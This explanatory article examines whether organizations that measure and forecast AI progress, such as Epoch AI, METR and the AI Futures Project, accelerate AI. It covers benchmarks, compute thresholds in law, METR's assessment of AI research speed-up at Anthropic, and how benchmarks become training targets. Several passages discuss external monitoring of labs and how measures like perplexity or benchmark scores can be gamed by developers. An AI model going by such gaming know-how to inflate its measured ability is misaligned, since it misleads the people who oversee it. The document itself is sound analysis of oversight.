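# Backfire risks of AI forecasting and progress-monitoring organizations

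## What AI progress monitors do and why they are accused of speeding AI up

Several organizations outside the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) measure how fast it is improving, forecast where it will go, or do both. Epoch AI, METR and the AI Futures Project are among the best known of these monitoring organizations. They publish most of their findings, mainly so that governments, companies and the public can prepare for more capable systems. People who build or finance AI also read the findings, and critics say the work therefore makes powerful AI arrive sooner. The argument centers on the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models.

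### Benchmarks, trends and timeline forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI models. FrontierMath, for example, is a collection of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI. A benchmark tends to be useful only for a short time, because once the leading models solve nearly all of its tasks, their scores are too close to tell them apart. Epoch AI addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from 41 benchmarks on one scale. When several models have been tested on the same two benchmarks, Epoch can work out which benchmark is harder. Chains of these overlaps let Epoch compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. A model gets a higher index for doing well on harder benchmarks.

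An index value means little by itself, so Epoch AI also fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve for each benchmark to turn the index back into an expected score. In its simplest form, the curve is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's index, D is the index at which a model gets half the tasks right, and a is the steepness. If the curve is steep, a small rise in the index takes models from failing the benchmark to nearly mastering it.

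METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is best known for the time horizon, which expresses an AI agent's ability as a length of human work. An agent here is a model with tools that let it act over many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it sets the task's length as the geometric mean of the completion times in successful attempts. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

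For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, that length was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure measures how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5's chance of success also varied widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are tidier than most paid work, and too few are long enough to test the newest models, so METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

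A scaling trend is a pattern in the growth of AI's inputs or abilities that is regular enough for people to extrapolate. The input that monitors follow most closely is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, puts it at 3 × 10^23 operations for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, nearly seventy times as many. For abilities, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year. The earlier version of METR's measurement gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same period, or growth of between four and five times a year, so the estimated growth rate depends a good deal on how METR measures it.

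A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The crudest way to make one is to extend a trend until it crosses a threshold. For example, GPT-5's horizon would have to double a little over four times to reach a 40-hour working week, which would take about 18 months if each doubling takes 131 days and 22 to 23 months if each takes 165. Forecasters then judge whether the trend will change and whether crossing the threshold would mean as much as it seems to, and the spread of their distribution reflects those doubts. The median is the date they think is as likely to be too early as too late. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), executive director Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. The project defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading lab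 would rather give up all its human software engineers than its AI for writing code.

### The organizations and who pays for them

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. It is now a nonprofit with databases of training compute, chips, data centers and investment. Its *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes how it uses permits and other records to track data centers' computing power, electricity use and construction schedules. It also tests new models itself.

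Most of Epoch's money comes from donors. The largest is the foundation Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists grants from it totaling about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch also does paid work. The same page names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among its partners, along with the investment firms Sequoia and Bridgewater and government bodies such as the EU AI Office. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the capabilities index, but Epoch holds full rights to the index. Epoch aims to charge at least what industry consultants charge, so that it doesn't accidentally subsidize its clients. It keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that they would pay off in the scenarios where its work matters most.

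METR is also a nonprofit, but its purpose is narrower. It tries to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Besides the time horizon, it publishes risk assessments of particular labs, including one in 2026 of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR lists donors such as the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. However, it accepts significant amounts of free model access from the labs, which it uses for engineering as well as evaluations.

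The AI Futures Project, also a nonprofit, forecasts AI timelines and writes scenarios. Its *AI 2027* follows a fictional leading lab month by month and has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and presented the result as a prediction, not a recommendation. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), though their medians were somewhat later. The website had drawn about a million visitors by the time the project appealed for donations in 2025. That September it reported $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that also supports Epoch and METR, and $3.05 million from private donors.

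Monitors use one another's output. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) named METR's assessment of Anthropic as their biggest single source of evidence in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast. They concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, the most bullish of them had given even odds of such AI arriving before 2029. One organization's measurement may thus affect AI development by reaching the public through another's forecast.

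The Forecasting Research Institute collects other people's judgments. Its *Introducing LEAP* announces a three-year panel of AI experts who answer repeated rounds of questions, with superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) for comparison. In one round, participants estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The main funder is again Open Philanthropy, which granted the institute $10.08 million over three years (*Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*) and a separate $1.07 million for the panel (*Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*).

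Metaculus runs a website where anyone can make forecasts, which it combines. It reports more than four million predictions on over 24,600 questions about AI and many other subjects. For a project with the data site Our World in Data, its best forecasters predicted 30 measures of human progress over the next hundred years, and expected AI to be a large driver of growth. Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose (Metaculus 2022). It sells private versions of its platform, workshops and the time of its top forecasters, but has also relied on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* and its list of related awards show three platform grants totaling $11.25 million.

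Other organizations are businesses funded by customers and investors. Artificial Analysis benchmarks AI models, and Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) compares Epoch's work with that of Artificial Analysis and other organizations. FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen build AI forecasting systems. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that such systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. AI progress is an exception, because top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year.

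### The charge

Acceleration means that powerful AI arrives sooner than it otherwise would. Critics have several mechanisms in mind when they accuse monitors of causing it, and each calls for its own kind of evidence:

- Benchmarks give developers a target. A team that can score every version of a model can tell which changes help, and a lab that tops a respected ranking has something to advertise.
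- Monitors may come to depend on lab money. An organization that sells tests to labs has a reason to build what labs want, and the lab that pays may get access that its rivals and the public lack.
- Investors treat trends and forecasts as signals. A line that points to hugely capable systems in a few years is a reason to buy chips and fund labs. Some monitors deal with investors directly: the services in Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* include forecasts of the AI market.
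- Rivals take fright. A company or government that learns how close a competitor is may hurry, and may drop precautions to do so.
- People move into AI development. Some read a forecast and decide to work on AI. Others learn the field at a monitor and then leave to build, as did the Epoch employees who founded Mechanize, a start-up that makes data for automating work.

Epoch AI concedes part of this. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in its 2025 statement that many of its projects, such as FrontierMath and its research on scaling, may help advance the state of the art. He added that Epoch chose those projects to improve public understanding, not to advance AI.

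Work meant to reduce the risks of AI backfires if it increases them on balance. A monitor that speeds up AI therefore backfires only if the harm from the extra speed exceeds the good its information does. Both the harm and the benefit shrink with replaceability, the degree to which others would have supplied the same information at about the same time. If a monitor publishes a trend in March that a bank's analysts would have published in June, investors and governments both learn about it only three months earlier than they otherwise would have.

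The accusation assumes that faster AI progress is more dangerous because preparation takes time. Researchers need years to learn how to control systems more capable than themselves, and legislatures and international negotiations are slow. METR holds a version of this view and warns that once the danger is plain, events could move too fast for anyone to respond. Lifland and colleagues go further, arguing that the labs are not on track to align AI that surpasses human researchers (make it pursue the goals people intend) and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. They want the industry to pause, or at least to slow down substantially.

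The case for monitoring AI progress rests on the same premise, because an early warning is useful only if responding takes time. A monitor and its critics can therefore fully agree about the danger of speed and still disagree about whether publishing a particular number helps preparation more than it hurts it.

Some people, both inside and outside these organizations, reject the premise that speeding AI up is harmful. Epoch AI says its staff are split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world. As an organization it is neutral on the question, and it takes on projects that may speed AI up or slow it down. Anyone who expects large benefits from AI will see delay as harmful. Others take the dangers seriously but doubt that every month of delay is equally valuable. They think delay is more valuable once there are dangerous systems to study and governments are paying attention, and that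 early investment may use up the easy improvements, making progress slower when delay is most valuable. Someone with this view could accept that monitors speed AI up and still deny that their work backfires.

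## How measurements and forecasts reach decision-makers

A measurement of AI progress helps people prepare only if someone attaches a threshold or an expectation to it and someone with the power to act then responds. The simplest examples are in law, where one statute sets both the threshold and the response.

### Compute thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model counts as posing a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless the developer can persuade the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework,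 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26. Both states kept this threshold from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above it, even though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use. OpenAI gave no figure for GPT-4, so the commonly cited one, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is an outside estimate. Researchers who later founded Epoch AI were collecting such estimates before either law existed. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues covered more than a hundred systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Legislators could use such data to see roughly which models a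 given threshold would cover. In late 2023, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered GPT-4 and very few other models.

It is harder to show that the data determined the numbers. Neither the European nor the Californian act mentions a dataset, and the round powers of ten suggest that drafters needed estimates accurate only to within a factor of a few.

Public data probably matters more for keeping the thresholds up to date. Epoch AI has estimated that compute for the largest training runs grows four to five times a year, a rate at which it increases tenfold in 17 to 20 months. By June 2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models above the European threshold. Better algorithms also let developers train more capable models with the same compute. Researchers measure the combined effect as "effective compute", which METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as the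 compute a developer would have needed to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold, but the laws count only the doubling in compute used. The Commission can change the European threshold, and California's Department of Technology has to review the state's definitions every year. Both will need to know which models a new threshold would cover.

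### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can estimate training compute from chips, electricity and time. They have much less evidence about how much AI is speeding up AI research, which is what METR and the AI Futures Project worry about most. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for this speed-up. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from growth in compute or other inputs.

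For most of 2026 the public had to rely on Anthropic's own account of how close AI was to doubling the speed of its research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it had problems with sample size and framing. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain of this in the private version. From the private version's figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. No measurement of this kind can distinguish 1.97 from 2, yet a reader of the public version would have thought that Anthropic was safely below its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in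 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic said it gave this access because it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on November 5.

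According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews with employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered both released and unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems.

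METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's documentation for a Haiku model had given about 1.7, and that including recent internal models, which outsiders could not see, raised the estimate to 1.9.

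The confidence interval leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choices. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for that gap. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is spurious, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning top models already solve most of the tasks. And one would expect the fastest progress on well-specified tasks. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its own finding that several public measures of AI had sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

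METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" in that direction.

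Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR disclosed two further details that affect how much trust is reasonable. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of its compute split between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures on compute allocation, AI's share of research work, and the oversight of AI agents. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such figures.

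### What followed from the assessment

In the week of METR's report, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had already argued that METR's findings meant Anthropic had met the threshold. It is unclear how much METR influenced the filing, because Anthropic had the same data and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose risks.

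The effect on forecasts is much easier to trace. Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published the AI Futures Project's new forecast. They converted METR's estimates into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone, which is about what one gets by assigning AI 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Their previous forecasts were less than three months old, and even the most aggressive of the distributions from their model had given such a speed-up by November less than a 4% chance. They then tried several ways to predict when AI would replace the best human researchers:

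- A straight-line extension of recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments, gave July or September 2027.
- An exponential extension of how much staff said AI sped up their work gave mid-2028.
- The project's full model, restricted to simulated histories that matched METR's estimate for November, gave a median of February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

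The estimates differ by more than a year because they apply different methods to much the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

Critics focused on how much AI would have to speed up research labor for METR's result to be right, which Cotra had already estimated. Overall capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if algorithms alone account for the doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor must have sped up four to nine times (the square of two to three). Because ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra guessed about ten times. In informal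 polls on Anthropic's internal chat, staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

Tadepalli (2026) had endorsed much of this reasoning, but argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that such figures are implausible. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI lets each researcher work seven times as fast. A lab would then progress equally fast with all its compute and no AI, or with its AI and only a fraction c of its compute, where c^0.45 = 7^−0.55. That makes c about 0.09, so the lab should be willing to give up as much as 91% of its experimental compute to keep its AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their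 team's compute, which implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because OpenAI's researchers work for a different lab and were comparing frontier models with GPT-5.2, an older model. Their answers therefore leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. But any conversion from researchers' speed to overall progress is uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that a fourfold speed-up of labor would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, while Tadepalli's own calculation required a sevenfold speed-up to make progress about 1.6 times as fast.

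Tadepalli's stronger objection concerns compute for experiments, whereas METR ruled out faster growth only in *training* compute. A lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If that compute grew at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model would predict progress 1.24 times as fast with no change in AI's help. Tadepalli (2026) concludes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a proportionate increase would bring AI's share of the acceleration below half. Whether to attribute the resulting speedup to compute or to AI is partly a matter of definition, since by his own account the lab buys the extra compute because of AI's help. The distinction matters to regulators because, as Tadepalli concludes, if experimental compute drives much of the acceleration, limits on it would slow the labs down.

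Tadepalli also denies that the report is evidence that superintelligence will arrive soon. METR looked at the automation of AI research, but most people who expect a long wait think the difficulty comes afterwards, for example in collecting data from other fields. Google DeepMind had also caught up in public models, even though its reported research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. Tadepalli would not expect this if help from AI determined which company leads.

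METR's report appears to have moved forecasters in a way that a similar number from Anthropic had not, which may mean that people trust an outside organization's judgment more than a company's own. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people, including METR's own staff, found the report surprising.

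### A proposed limit based on perplexity

METR's assessment took eleven weeks and depended on one company's cooperation. A limit that several labs agree to would need something easier to check, and in late November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text. Text reaches a model in small pieces called tokens. If p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it, and there are N tokens, then

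perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss, and lower is better for both.

On November 22, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which records how well its base models (those that have only been pretrained on text) predict OpenAI's own code. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. A week later, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would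 change over time, and a lab would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The measure they suggested came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Perplexity has two advantages for this purpose. It doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and a lab can calculate it during training with little compute. On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

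In their 2025 forecasting study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute avoided using perplexity to measure ability because it does not capture gains from post-training, including those behind reasoning models. They instead defined ability by how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge each model's economic value. This is a better definition, but labs could not use it to settle a dispute about compliance.

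The measure would also be easy to game. Labs can train on the test text if it is public, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement if it is private, as OpenAI's code is. A lab close to the limit could also stop improving its base model and work on reinforcement learning instead, where gains would barely show up in the measure. The limit would then slow pretraining research and speed up reinforcement learning, and outsiders would know less than before about how capable the models were. Labs might accept this if pretraining is the more dangerous route, but nobody has shown that it is.

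### How accurate the forecasts have been

Thresholds trigger action only after something has happened or nearly happened. A government that needs years to pass a law has to act on forecasts, and recent forecasts have underestimated how quickly AI abilities would improve. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and Todd himself with 18 months of actual progress. Some of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

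| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
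| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| When AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies overestimated it. Todd thinks that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. These results give some reason to doubt that disinterested forecasters provide more reliable numbers than people with a commercial interest in AI.

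Todd graded his own forecasts, and his misses were not independent of one another. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the new trend held, he and others who hedged this way were wrong about many things at once. He and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on output and employment by now, and his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading labs by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The record therefore supports raising forecasts of benchmark scores more than forecasts of AI's effects on society.

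In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and METR asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance of a threefold acceleration, the event that METR would later look for at Anthropic. This meant some two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows as much, in relative terms, as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When the question assumed AI that beats human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians moved to 20.5% and 18%. This is useful to monitors because it identifies a measurement that would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. But the groups still disagreed about what acceleration would do to the world. Superforecasters put every extreme social outcome in the survey below 0.5%, while experts put every one above 18%. With only 18 participants, the study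 is only suggestive, and METR's doubling at Anthropic does not settle the question because it uses a different baseline.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. After *AI 2027*, which gave 2027 as its most likely date, the project released a new model in December 2025 that put full automation of coding roughly three years later than its old model had, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to help less with research before full automation. They moved their dates earlier again in the spring of 2026, and by late summer they estimated that the world was moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. METR then reported the kind of early research speed-up that they had lowered their expectations for, and by November they judged that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

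Forecasts can reasonably change direction, because forecasters who could tell which way their next revision would go should already have made it. The size of the changes is more troubling for readers who want to plan, because a median date from this project may move by a year or more within months.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, also finds that AI scenarios have been less accurate about politics than about technology. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was right about chatbots, agents and the size of training runs, but mostly wrong about politics and culture. For example, he expected a big surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines. *AI 2027* had China centralizing its AI labs by mid-2026, but China's leading labs still compete with each other. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly determine how AI goes, and no trend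 line shows how voters will respond to an accident or whether the United States and China will negotiate.

### What an error costs, and who can act

If a forecast predicts powerful AI too early, a government may spend money on preparations it doesn't need yet, or write rules for systems that turn out differently. People may also ignore the next warning. A forecast that is too late leaves legislators and safety researchers with their work unfinished. An error of a couple of years matters because lawmaking is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

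Preparing needlessly and being caught unprepared are rarely equally harmful. Suppose the first causes a loss of W, the second causes a loss of L, and preparation would prevent all of L. Someone who thinks powerful AI will arrive soon with probability p should prepare if pL is greater than (1 − p)W, which means p is greater than W/(W + L). If being unprepared is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10%. In the study of threefold acceleration, the experts' 20% would then justify preparing and the superforecasters' 8% would not, even though both groups thought the event unlikely. If being unprepared is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%, and both groups should prepare despite their disagreement. The decision therefore depends heavily on how the decision-maker values the two losses, which no monitor can measure.

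Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027. This favors steps worth taking whether or not something decisive happens that year, such as securing models against theft. It also limits the value of forecasts. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by choosing after learning it than by choosing without it. If the person would do the same thing whatever the forecast, that value is zero, even if the forecast is perfectly accurate.

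Information also has no value to a person who cannot respond to it. Anthropic can act on its own threshold, but a member of Congress who reads METR's public report lacks the evidence to judge it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Others doubt that there is any plan for the information to serve. One of them is Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI.

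Readers also differ in how quickly they can act. An investor can respond to a new forecast the day it appears and a rival lab can move staff within weeks, while legislators may need years. For publication to help on balance, someone responsible for safety must be able and willing to use the information before other readers' responses eliminate the extra time it was meant to provide.

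## How a benchmark becomes a target for developers

AI developers can respond to a monitoring organization's work faster than almost anyone else. Benchmarks are the easiest kind of work for them to use because a benchmark comes with tasks, a scoring rule and a score to beat, whereas a developer who reads a forecast must still decide what to build.

### From a low score to a training environment

Monitors choose tasks that current models mostly fail, because a test that models already pass can't record further progress. In a January note for METR (2026), a main author on its time-horizon paper explained that benchmark makers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. Funders have wanted similar tasks. In late 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents, and it eventually granted $25 million. It asked for realistic tasks, the hardest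 of which would take a professional a few hours or more, and for scores that would rise gradually as models improved, for example through partial credit.

These properties help developers as well as forecasters. A low score on realistic work identifies something models do poorly that customers might pay for, and partial credit shows a team whether a small change to a model helped. Open Philanthropy conceded that such benchmarks could plausibly accelerate dangerous AI, but went ahead because it judged the benefits greater.

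A developer that adopts the goal needs training environments for reinforcement learning, which are programs that give a model tasks and grade its attempts. The METR author points out that any benchmark with an automatic grader can serve as one. A lab doesn't need the test itself, because it can write thousands of similar tasks or buy them from a data company. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, and METR had published descriptions of its tasks. A lab that trained on similar tasks could have noticeably raised its model's time horizon if the model solved one or two more of those 14.

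When the score then rises, the developer may have gained a real ability sooner than it otherwise would have. It may have gained that ability at the expense of another, by moving staff and compute. Or the score may have risen without any gain in ability. Tests on other tasks can help to tell these apart:

| What happened | New tasks of the same kind | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Ability gained sooner | Scores rise too | Scores keep to their trend or rise faster |
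| Ability shifted | Scores rise too | Scores fall behind their trend |
| Higher score only | Scores barely rise | Scores keep to their trend |

An inflated score doesn't make AI more capable, and the effort spent inflating it may even slow a lab down, but the score can still mislead investors and rivals.

### The historical case: speech and images

The best evidence that shared tests can drive a field is decades old. In 1966 a US government panel chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs found that machine translation had made little useful progress, and funding collapsed. Pierce was equally critical of speech recognition. When the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a new speech program in the mid-1980s, it needed a way to show results, so it adopted what became known as the common task method. Every team worked on the same task with the same training data, and a government standards laboratory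 scored their systems on data it had withheld.

The method spread to translation, document search and other language research. The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), calls it part of the "secret sauce" of machine learning. On one collection of recorded telephone calls, a strong IBM system got 43% of words wrong in 1995, and its successor got 5.5% wrong in 2017. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from shared tests, because computers also became far faster and nobody ran a comparable speech research program without such tests.

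ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs released in 2009, became a target for computer vision developers. Entrants in its annual contest could make five guesses at what a picture showed. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet missed 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Most serious entrants soon switched to neural networks, and by 2015 the best error rate was under 4%. The gains were largely real. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) tested models on new pictures collected by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old pictures almost always did better on the new ones too.

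Today's monitors probably have less influence than ImageNet or DARPA had. ImageNet gave researchers more than a million labeled pictures to train on, and DARPA paid its teams to take part. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, most of them private, and the frontier labs have plenty of money and goals of their own.

### How quickly models catch up

Recent benchmarks have lasted months, whereas ImageNet lasted years. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the hardest, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

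| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Under 2% (at release, late 2024) | 94% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (early 2025) | 44.7% (spring 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

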